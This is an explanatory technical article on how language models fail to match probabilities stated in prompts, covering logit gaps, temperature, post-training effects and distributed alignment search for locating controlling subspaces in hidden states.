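# Where language models represent numeric probabilities: finding controlling subspaces with distributed alignment search

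## Stated probabilities, next-token probabilities and hidden states

A language model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text). Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Some prompts also state probabilities. For example, a user may ask for one toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, or for one reply from a population that splits 70 to 30 on some question. The network's probabilities should then match the ones in the prompt, but they are often far off. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding the part of a network's internal state that controls an answer, so it may help trace this error to its source.

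Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave GPT-4o a sentence in which Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The sentence stops just before naming the colour of the marble he grabs. GPT-4o assigned 99.7% of its probability to "red", though the correct probability is 99/197, a little over 50%.

The stated probability is the chance given in the prompt, either directly ("70%") or through counts, as with the marbles. The next-token probability is the probability the network assigns to each possible next token, and a sampled answer is a single draw from this distribution. The reported probability is the number the model writes when the user asks it for the chance of red. It can be right even when the next-token probability is badly wrong.

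*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which a model's samples don't match the probabilities it states. The prompt gave outcome A a 70% chance and outcome B a 30% chance, and asked for one draw. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

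Two hundred identical answers are strong evidence of a lopsided next-token probability, but that probability can also be measured directly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Sample What You Say* with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For a coin with a stated 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a next-token probability of 0.678, so the error is present before any token is sampled.

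A correct reported probability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that writes "70%" after a prompt containing "70%" may only have copied the number. In experiments by Arabi and colleagues, the small Qwen model correctly named the type and parameters of most distributions. But when it had to write a probability for each outcome of less familiar distributions, those probabilities were as inaccurate as its draws.

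### From tokens to logits

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work adopts. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the layers so far. Below, "hidden state" means the residual stream at one position after one layer.

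In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms what the current position holds. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps in detail. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The last position, where the network predicts the next token, is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. In the marble sentence, the counts 98 and 99 appear near the beginning, so they can affect the colour only if attention carries them, or something computed from them, to the last position.

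After the last layer the network converts the final hidden state h into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. Each token v has its own vector u_v, and its logit is the inner product

z_v = h · u_v.

(Most models rescale h just before this step, which does not matter here.) The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

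p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w).

Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between logits carry information.

### The logit gap

Dividing the softmax expression for "red" by the one for "blue" cancels the total and leaves

ln(p_red / p_blue) = z_red − z_blue.

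If red and blue are the only outcomes and red has probability p, the logit gap must equal the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For a stated 70%, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It is 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. For the marbles, the correct gap is ln(99/98), or about 0.01. GPT-4o's 99.7% corresponds to a gap of about 5.8, assuming the remaining probability was all on blue.

The size of an error is easier to see in the logit gap than in the probabilities, which flatten out near 100%. Jang and colleagues measured gaps between the top two tokens that ranged from 3.75 to over 16 across their tasks. At a gap of 3.75, the favoured outcome has almost 98% of the probability, and at 14 the other outcome comes up less than once in a million draws. Users can make a model's output more or less random by changing the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. Shrinking a gap of 14 to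 the 0.85 that a 70/30 split requires would take a temperature near 17, but the interface that Jang and colleagues used stops at 2.

Changing the temperature can't correct a logit gap that has the wrong sign. The coin with a 0.5% chance of heads requires a gap of −5.3 between heads and tails. The small Qwen model's probability of 0.678 for heads corresponds to a gap of about +0.7, and dividing that by a positive temperature can't make it negative.

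Measuring the gap takes some care because an outcome can be written with different tokens or split across several. "Red", "red" and the same words with a leading space are separate tokens, so Lovering and colleagues add up their probabilities. The tokenizer in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) splits "tails" into two tokens, so the probability of tails is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. For closed models, outside researchers can use only the probabilities the company exposes. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which were enough to show that GPT-4.1 gave heads a probability of 0.999 when asked to flip a fair coin.

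Next-token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that the model may already have chosen an outcome in its reasoning, in which case the probabilities after it reflect that earlier choice. One can either switch the reasoning off or count answers over many calls. Such counts suggest that newer models can still miss the requested probabilities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to pick one of four servers with equal probability, picked the third in 70% of 1,024 calls.

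### Two meanings of calibration

Lovering and colleagues call a model calibrated to its context if its probabilities for the outcomes are proportional to the chances given in the context. GPT-4o fails at this calibration to a stated probability on the marbles. In most of machine learning, "calibration" instead means confidence calibration, where a model's answers are right about as often as its confidence suggests. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model that answers with near certainty that "strawberry" contains two Rs is poorly calibrated in this sense. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the strawberry example, calls a failure "probabilistic" when sampled outcomes do not match a specified distribution and "semantic" when confidence does not match correctness.

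Testing confidence calibration requires many questions with known answers, because a single right or wrong answer can't show whether 80% confidence was justified. One prompt is enough to test calibration to a stated probability, because the prompt contains the correct number. A model that is good at one may not be good at the other, and it may use different internal mechanisms for each. Finding where a model represents its confidence in a trivia answer therefore doesn't show where it represents a 70% probability stated by the user.

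Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that whether a model is wrong to put all its probability on the likelier outcome depends on the task. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model meant to continue text the way people write it should reproduce writers' habits in mentioning heads and tails. A model meant to guess the next toss should always guess heads. This is right 70% of the time, whereas guessing heads at random on 70% of tosses is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They recommend that anyone who wants the chance itself ask the model to state it in words. They add that the later stages of training reward single responses, never distributions, and that a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best response.

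The argument is somewhat convincing for the marble sentence, which doesn't specify whether to guess a color or draw one at random. Red is the better guess, though by only one marble. The argument is much weaker when the prompt explicitly asks for one draw from a distribution, as in the experiments by Jang and colleagues and by Arabi and colleagues. Good guessing also doesn't explain why the Qwen model assigned 0.678 to heads for a coin that almost never lands heads, since tails is the better guess. It is fair to expect calibration to a stated probability when the prompt asks for a draw, and a test of calibration should ask for one explicitly.

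### Directions and subspaces

A hidden state with 4,096 entries is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and the amount of v in a state h is the number h · v. For the final hidden state h, the logit gap is z_red − z_blue = h · (u_red − u_blue), so only the component of h along u_red − u_blue affects the choice between the colours. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls this direction the logit difference direction. In a calibrated model, h · (u_red − u_blue) would be 0.85 whenever the prompt gives red a 70% chance.

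A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining k independent directions. Any hidden state splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it, so an experimenter can overwrite the first part without changing the second. Elhage and colleagues describe subspaces as a kind of separate storage within the residual stream. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, different heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap, and what one layer writes stays there until another removes it. They also observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read and write it, would not change the model's behavior, so individual entries of the vector have no special status. If the network stores a stated probability in the residual stream, the probability need not be in any one entry, and one has to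 search among directions.

Such a search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to linear subspaces. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites studies that intervene on networks as its empirical basis. The hypothesis may not hold for every quantity in every model.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

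The easiest way to look for a quantity in a model's hidden states is to train a probe. This involves collecting hidden states from, say, a thousand marble prompts with different counts, then fitting a linear formula, w · h + b, that predicts the stated chance of red from the hidden state h. If the formula predicts accurately on new prompts, the hidden state contains the information in a form that simple arithmetic can recover.

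A probe can find that information even if the network doesn't use it. At the position of the token "70", a probe for the number 70 will almost certainly succeed, because the network has just placed that token's vector there. Further along, the network may carry the information without using it. The information may also correlate with something else that the network does use, such as which colour is more common.

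Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe reads from a model differs from the information the model uses. They took a probe that detects true statements from the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke those states down into many features that they could switch off in groups. The features that the probe relied on most and the ones that drove the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that mattered to both flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for equally large groups that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. This is one probe on one model, but it shows that a probe's weights can't be assumed to indicate which features are causally important.

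*Intervention* means changing the hidden state in the middle of a run and watching the output. The simplest form is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the state. Suppose the probe gives 0.3 for some prompt. Adding 0.4 · w / |w|² to the hidden state raises the probe's value to 0.7 by construction, so the test is whether the logit gap also changes. If the network uses this direction as the chance of red and is otherwise calibrated, the gap should move from −0.85 to +0.85. If the gap does not change, either the network does not use the probed quantity at that point or the probe has found the wrong direction for it.

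Sometimes a direction that can be used to read a property from the hidden states also controls that property, even if the model represents it elsewhere too. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction to the hidden states reliably switched the language several models wrote in. Removing the same direction did not entirely erase the language, so the models must also have represented it elsewhere.

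The aim is to find a controlling subspace for the stated probability. Replacing the content of such a subspace changes the model's answer in the way a specific hypothesis predicts. DAS learns these subspaces from such replacements, taking the new content from the model's run on a different prompt. It requires access to the hidden states, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o, but open models with the same fault are easy to find. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed the 70/30 target of Jang and colleagues by 30 percentage points, as GPT-4o did.

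Some information about the stated probability evidently reaches the output. When Jang and colleagues swapped the chances in their prompt so that B had 70%, GPT-4o's answer moved from A to B. The output reflected which outcome was likelier, but not by how much. The model's correct report of the probability doesn't show where the network lost the rest, because that report comes from a different run. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), for example, the prompt for the next toss of a coin and the prompt for its chance of heads differ only in their closing line, but that line sets the network a different task. In the next-toss run, the probability that the network can report in the other run may never reach the last position, or may reach it without affecting the logits.

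## Marbles and coins: how models miss the probabilities they are given

Lovering and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts in their study. In one, with 99 red marbles and 98 blue ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. They made the prompts by filling three sets of templates with different words and numbers. The largest set has 165,000 prompts about marbles, shirts or paint in two colours. Another set has word problems with more varied scenes, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third set asks for a whole number drawn uniformly from a short interval, for example from 2 up to but not including 5.

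They tested four GPT models and the base and chat versions of eight open models. The base versions have only learned to continue text, while the chat versions have had further training, known as post-training, to follow instructions. Before each marble sentence, the chat models received an instruction such as "Produce tokens with probability calibrated to the numbers in context." The instruction weakens Wagner and Abend's objection that the sentence may call for the best guess.

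The score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. Here it comes down to the straight-line distance between the correct list of probabilities and the model's list. If two colours share all the probability, that is

score = √2 · |q − p|,

where p is the stated probability of one colour and q is the model's next-token probability for it. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, the chance of white is 0.658. A model that puts everything on white misses by 0.342 and scores 0.48. A perfect score is 0.

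The table compares two of the models with simple rules on the colour prompts. The last column gives the average miss, which is the score divided by √2.

| Rule or model | Score | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger count | 0.15 | 11 points |
| A random split, never far from even | 0.27 | 19 points |
| GPT-3.5, the best model | 0.30 | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 points |
| 100% on the larger count | 0.47 | 33 points |
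| 100% on the colour named first | 0.71 | 50 points |

A rule that always assigns 70% to the larger count beats every model. The rule ignores how much larger that count is, but it does well because the more common colour has an average chance of about 67% in these prompts. On the word problems, the same rule scores 0.17, while no chat model scores better than 0.48. Assigning 100% to the larger count scores 0.44, so the chat models did worse than a rule that makes no attempt at calibration.

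The wording of the templates doesn't seem to be the cause. When Lovering and colleagues tried 500 new introductions and 500 new templates on three of the chat models, the scores changed little. The models came within a few points of the right probability for only a small share of the prompts.

### Words and order against numbers

Lovering and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with fixed patterns, such as always picking the larger count or always picking the colour named first, to find out what the models do instead. One prompt can't separate these patterns, because the first colour may also be the more common one, so they used sets of 100 prompts in which the first colour had the larger count half of the time. The GPT models mostly picked the larger count, while many of the open models often picked by position. GPT-4o-mini switched between the two depending on the colours. It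 tended to pick the larger count when white was named first and purple second, but when purple came first it picked purple almost regardless of the counts, giving purple a probability of 99.8% for a bag of 51 purple and 98 white marbles.

The published probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B give a rough estimate of how much the words themselves affect the model's predictions. For 51 purple and 98 white marbles, in that order, the model assigned 68.7% to purple and 27.9% to white, a logit gap of +0.90 in favour of purple. For 51 white and 98 purple, it assigned 95.5% to purple and 2.7% to white, a gap of +3.57. The correct gaps are −0.65 and +0.65.

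Suppose the gap is the sum of three parts, due to the counts, the order and the words. Exchanging the two words flips the sign of the first two parts but leaves the third unchanged. The part due to the words is then the average of the two gaps, about +2.2. This preference for "purple" is more than three times the correct gap. The estimate comes from only one pair of prompts, and the parts may not simply add up, but it gives a sense of how strongly a preference for one word can interfere with the effect of the counts.

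Lovering and colleagues also measured how often each number occurs in Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. On the colour prompts, base models were worse calibrated when the two counts differed more in frequency (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71), while the GPT models were better calibrated (−0.40 to −0.61). The GPT result may have little to do with frequency. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so two counts that differ greatly in frequency often differ greatly in size too. A model that always picks the larger count is nearly right when the bag holds 10 marbles of one colour and 99 of the other.

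### Drawing an outcome and describing the distribution

A model could miss the marble probabilities because it can't divide 99 by 197. Jang and colleagues removed the need for division by stating the percentages in the prompt. They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the sampled and stated probabilities. For two outcomes, this is |q − p|, where q is the sampled probability of one outcome and p is its stated probability. GPT-4o chose A in all 200 samples when the target was 70/30, so its error was 0.30.

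GPT-4o's error, averaged over five targets that included a fair coin and some five-way distributions, was 0.52 when the prompt asked for one draw per call. Seven changes to the prompt left the error between 0.43 and 0.52. These included telling the model how often it had given each answer before, showing it 20 example draws, and naming the bias and asking the model to counteract it. When the prompt asked for the probabilities themselves, the error fell to 0.03.

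The stated numbers do affect the draws. For a target with equal chances of 1 and 5 and no chance of 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o answered 1 every time, so it avoided the zero-probability numbers but didn't follow the even split. In the 70/30 task, including the percentages in the prompt raised the logit gap from 6.5 to 14.75. This made the answer more lopsided, as if 70% were a hint about which answer to give.

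One of the prompts had GPT-4o follow a standard sampling procedure, in which it wrote down a random number between 0 and 1, then answered A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied this rule correctly in all 200 replies, but its random numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. GPT-4o can evidently use the 0.7 when it writes out the steps, and the error here came from its choice of random numbers.

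Models do much better when the prompt supplies the random number. Gu and colleagues gave models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and let them reason before answering. Those with at least 4 billion parameters used it to draw fairly from ten digits. A larger model also reproduced an uneven distribution over four directions (20%, 40%, 30% and 10%).

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to describe how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, without giving it any results to copy. Its descriptions had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 individual respondents. Copying therefore can't be the only reason describing is more accurate than sampling, although the model was estimating public opinion here, not reproducing stated probabilities.

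### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

At temperature T, a logit gap of Δ gives the favoured outcome a probability of

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

With a gap of 14 and T = 2, the highest temperature that OpenAI's interface allows, the likelier outcome has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷), or 99.9%. The other outcome would come up about once in 1,100 draws.

Even without this limit, no single temperature would work, because the right one depends on the prompt. GPT-4o's gap on the 70/30 task was 14.75, which would require a temperature of 17.4. In a five-way task, its top two answers should have been at 40% and 30%, a gap of 0.29, but the measured gap was over 16, which would require a temperature of at least 56. The marble prompt would require about 570, since its gap is 5.8 and should be 0.01. If two outcomes are equally likely, the gap should be zero, and no finite temperature can reduce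 a nonzero gap to zero.

High temperatures also raise the probability of every other token. Suppose 50,000 tokens have logits 30 below the top answer's. At T = 1, each is about ten trillion times less likely than that answer, but at T = 17, each is only about six times less likely. Together they would take nearly all the probability, leaving little for the two valid answers. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as far as 10 and found that the models increasingly failed to give a readable number, and the readable numbers still did not fit the target distribution.

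Someone with access to the logits could discard the invalid tokens and choose a temperature for each prompt. But choosing the temperature requires already knowing the correct probability, and someone who knows that could draw the outcome with ordinary software instead.

### Newer models

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each probability. When the given probability was 45%, the model answered "1" in 2% of the calls. The share of 1s was near zero for probabilities below 50% and near one for probabilities above it. Raising the temperature to 2 made almost no difference, and seven other models showed the same pattern.

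At exactly 50%, words and positions still affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, and it favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien". When the favoured word's stated probability fell to 49%, Gemini never chose it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, often answered according to colour rather than the counts. This may be because two percentages are easier to compare than two counts in a story, or because Gemini is a newer model that reasons before it answers. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

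With three outcomes, the models didn't always pick the most likely one. When the prompt gave "0" a 50% chance, "1" a 40% chance and "2" a 10% chance, the share of 0s ranged from none to all across five models. "Choose the most probable answer" therefore describes the models' behavior well for two outcomes, but not in general.

Yang and Zhang also gave the models a practical problem that only implied the probability. The models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes, given 1,000 earlier matches for gene A and 1,500 for gene B. All five models calculated that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B almost every time.

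Asking for several draws in one reply brings the average closer to the stated probability, but the draws aren't independent. With two draws at a stated 49%, the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1", so the model was making up for its earlier answer. With ten draws at 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" in most replies, whereas independent draws would give three or more in 18% of replies. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) argues more generally that an experiment that collects all its samples from one reply can't show whether a model is able to draw independently. A study of hidden states therefore needs to read the first answer of a fresh call.

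More recent models show some progress. Jang and colleagues gave the 70/30 task to five more models. GPT-5.4 chose the likelier option in 77% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time. Across five models and five targets, 21 of the 25 errors were above 0.20. In the server test of Gu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never inspected one of the four servers. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly. Hu and colleagues describe models as able to state probabilities but unable to enact them. That description is too strong for GPT-5.4 on two outcomes, but it fits most of the other results.

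### Base models and the effect of post-training

Base models come closer to the target than their post-trained versions in several of these tests. Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the next-token probabilities. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% on a single digit, while its base version gave every digit between 5% and 14%. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the average error over five targets rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B.

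In one exception to these averages, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B came within 2 points of the 70/30 target, closer than its base version. But it missed the 50/50 target for a fair coin by 41 points. A model that favors one answer whatever the prompt says will match some stated probability by luck, so testing one target is not enough to show that a model follows the stated probability.

A spread-out distribution is not necessarily calibrated either. On Lovering and colleagues' colour prompts, the base models were about as uncertain between the two colours as they should have been, while the chat models were far too certain. But the base models assigned only 30% to 54% of their total probability to the two colours, and their scores were mostly no better than the chat models'.

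The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, released a version from each stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could track the error across stages. It rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training to imitate example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show how much each would raise the error alone. More training in general doesn't seem to explain the increase. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the Qwen2.5 base model and trained on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

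The comparison of base and chat models has a weakness, because the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models saw none. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They took the difference between the tuned and the base weights and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

θ(α) = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base).

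At α = 0 this is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the tuned model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose steadily from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.291 at 0.5 and 0.459 at 1. It rose further, to 0.519, at α = 1.25, which is past the released model. For OLMo-2, the error rose similarly between the base model and the first stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410.

This is good evidence that the weight changes from post-training cause much of the error in these two models, but we can't infer much from it about what those changes do inside the network. They could weaken the path that carries the stated probability, or leave it intact and add a strong bias towards a single answer.

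### Repairing the behaviour with more training

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw numbers from stated distributions. The models came from four families and ranged from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt named one of 24 types of distribution, gave its parameters and asked for a single number.

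They compared two training methods. In the first, the target is the whole next-token distribution. The program lists the valid answers with their probabilities, then adds up the probabilities of all answers that begin with each possible token. It repeats this after each further token of an answer. For a coin with a 70% chance of "1", the first-token target is 0.7 on "1" and 0.3 on "0". The second method draws single answers according to their probabilities and trains the model to predict them, with a fresh draw each time a prompt appears.

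Single answers are enough because of how the standard training loss works. If a fraction p of the training answers are "1" and the model gives "1" a probability of q, the average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = p. If the model instead got a fixed reward for "1" and none for "0", its average reward would be q, which is largest at q = 1. A preference for certainty can also come from imitating example answers, if each prompt appears with only one answer. This would fit the OLMo-2 results, where the error already rose in the imitation stage, before any reward.

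Baldelli and colleagues tested both methods on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training set, including the biased coin and a six-way choice with stated probabilities. Both methods cut the typical error by a factor of two to four, and the improvement held under four rewordings of the prompt. Changing the temperature of the original models was less effective. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, only the smallest of the 12 models beat its retrained versions.

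Many of the models got worse at arithmetic word problems, possibly because the training rewarded short answers without reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues themselves recommend an ordinary random number generator for drawing from a distribution that someone has written down.

The repair shows that these networks can turn a stated distribution into roughly the right next-token probabilities without reasoning in text, so the original error isn't a limit of the architecture. The first method took only 189 training steps, which suggests that the models already had much of the necessary mechanism, though a short training run can also create a new one.

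The training changed only the attention weights, but this does not show what had been going wrong. Attention moves information between positions, so the stated probability may not have been reaching the last position before training. But attention also writes to the last position, so the new weights could just as well shrink an oversized logit gap or cancel a preference for a certain word. Baldelli and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

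### Four ways to lose a probability

For the earlier bag of 51 purple and 98 white marbles, the chance of drawing white is 66%, so the logit gap between white and purple should be 0.65. The network can go wrong in at least four ways.

In a computation failure, the network never computes the 66% during the run that picks the colour. It might compare 51 with 98 and represent only that white is more common. In a routing failure, the network computes the probability at an earlier position, such as the second count, but attention doesn't carry it to the last position. In a readout failure, the probability reaches the last position, but the remaining layers don't convert it into the right logit gap. They may not use it at all, or may produce near certainty for any probability over 50%. In a competition failure, the probability correctly contributes 0.65 to the logit gap, but something else outweighs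 it, such as a bias of 2.2 toward "purple". More than one of these failures can happen in the same run.

Behaviour alone rules out some versions of these explanations. A model that correctly describes a distribution has the general ability to work with it. This rules out a computation failure caused by lacking that ability, but only for the run in which the model gives the description. Models also fail when the prompt gives "70%" instead of counts, which leaves less to compute, so difficulty with division can't be the whole explanation.

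We can also rule out a complete routing failure for two-outcome prompts with stated percentages. GPT-4o's answer moved from A to B when the two percentages were swapped, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a change of a single point, so some information that depends on the numbers must reach the output. But a network that carried only "A is likelier" to the last position would give the same results, so the size of the probability may still be lost on the way.

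Competition is easier to test without looking inside the model, because an experimenter can change the words or their order and keep the numbers fixed. If the model's probabilities change, as they do for Llama-3.1-8B, those cues are competing with the numbers; otherwise, those cues can be ruled out. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at a stated 49%, word and position preferences can't explain the missing 1s, since the model's answers went against those preferences. A general tendency towards one confident answer could still be competing with the stated probability, but swapping words wouldn't reveal it.

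This leaves three explanations for the step at 50%, all consistent with the outputs. The network may compute only which outcome is more likely. It may compute the full probability but fail to pass it to the part of the network that produces the answer. Or it may pass the probability on, but that part then uses only whether it is above one half. Each explanation implies a different pattern in the hidden states, and testing them requires replacing parts of those states and checking whether the answer changes.

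## How distributed alignment search works

Replacing part of a hidden state tests an explanation only if the experimenter has predicted how the answer should change. DAS takes this prediction from a causal model, which is a small program, with named variables, that may describe what the network computes. It then searches the hidden state for a subspace that plays the role of one of these variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced the method, and most later versions change only one or two of its steps.

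### From an explanation to a prediction

A causal model has inputs, intermediate variables and an output, with a rule that computes each variable from earlier ones. For a bag of 51 purple and 98 white marbles, one causal model computes the chance of white and outputs white with probability 98/149 and purple with probability 51/149. Another computes only which colour is more common and always picks that one. Both models favour white, so knowing which colour the network favours doesn't show which model describes it better.

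An interchange intervention can distinguish such models using two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the causal model on the source and records the value of one variable. They then run the model on the base with that variable fixed at the recorded value, and recompute everything that depends on it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example with two-digit addition. The base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The proposed causal model adds the ones digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if their sum reaches ten, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. If we run the base with the source's carry, the ones digit stays 2 and the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the causal model predicts 32.

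The answer 32 is useful because it differs from both the base's correct answer (42) and the source's (77). Copying the source's answer into the base run would give 77. If the network answers 32 after a swap, the swapped part probably acts as the carry.

Good pairs of base and source inputs therefore make rival hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question with options labeled X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. After the swap, the network should answer A, the fourth label in the base, if the subspace holds the position of the correct option, and D if it holds the label itself.

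Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used this approach to separate three competing cues. In their prompts, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could use the pronoun introduced with the technician ("they"), the most recent pronoun ("she") or the stereotype for the job ("he"). They built source prompts in which two cues gave the same pronoun and the third gave a different one. In six open models, the subspace for the most recent pronoun was clearly distinct, but the other two behaved much like a single subspace, which shows that variables that are separate in a causal model may share a subspace in the network.

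### Swapping part of a hidden state

The next step is to make the same swap in the network. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and picks a site, meaning one token position after one layer. They record the hidden state at this site for the source prompt, h_source, and for the base prompt, h_base. They then replace the base state with

h' = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base),

and let the remaining layers run as usual.

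If the hidden state has d entries, Q is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Each column is a vector of length one, at right angles to the others. Multiplying the difference between the two states by Qᵀ gives k numbers, which measure how far apart the states are along each column's direction. Multiplying these numbers by Q turns them back into a vector with d entries, which the formula adds to the base state. The new state matches the source along these k directions and the base in every direction at right angles to them.

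Geiger and colleagues performed the swap by rotating the whole state with a d × d matrix, exchanging the first k coordinates and rotating back, which gives the same h'. In a large network whose states have 4,096 entries, that matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while ten directions need only 40,960. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore learned only the k directions that take part in the swap.

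### An example with two neurons

Take a network whose hidden state has just two entries, or neurons, h₁ and h₂. Its log odds of answering "heads" are

h₁ + h₂ − 5.

The base state is (1, 3), which gives log odds of −1 and a probability of 0.27. The source state is (5, 1), which gives log odds of +1 and a probability of 0.73. If the causal model has a single variable for the chance of heads, the probability after the swap should be 0.73.

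The natural direction to try is q = (1, 1)/√2, along which both neurons increase equally. The source differs from the base by (4, −2). The component of this difference along q is (4 − 2)/√2 = √2, and √2 times q is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the base gives (2, 4), whose log odds are +1, as predicted.

| What is swapped | New state | Log odds | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |
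| Neuron 1 | (5, 3) | +3 | 0.95 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 4) | +1 | 0.73 |
| The whole state | (5, 1) | +1 | 0.73 |

Swapping neuron 1 overshoots, and swapping neuron 2 moves the probability the wrong way. The sum of the two neurons determines the chance of heads exactly, but someone who tested only single neurons could conclude that the network has no variable for it. Swapping the whole state also gives 0.73, but it replaces everything else in the state. The swap along q keeps the difference between the neurons at 2, as in the base, so it preserves any information stored in that difference.

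Geiger and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It answers correctly for all four input pairs, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). Taking the first input from the source should change the answer to "true". Swapping the first neuron gives a score of −0.26, which still means "false". If we undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, the score is +0.08, which means "true".

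### Learning the directions

In the two-neuron example, we can read the right direction off the formula for the log odds. Real networks don't come with such a formula, so DAS learns Q by gradient descent. For each training pair, the causal model supplies the answer y* that the swap should produce. The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over N pairs:

L(Q) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(y* | base, h').

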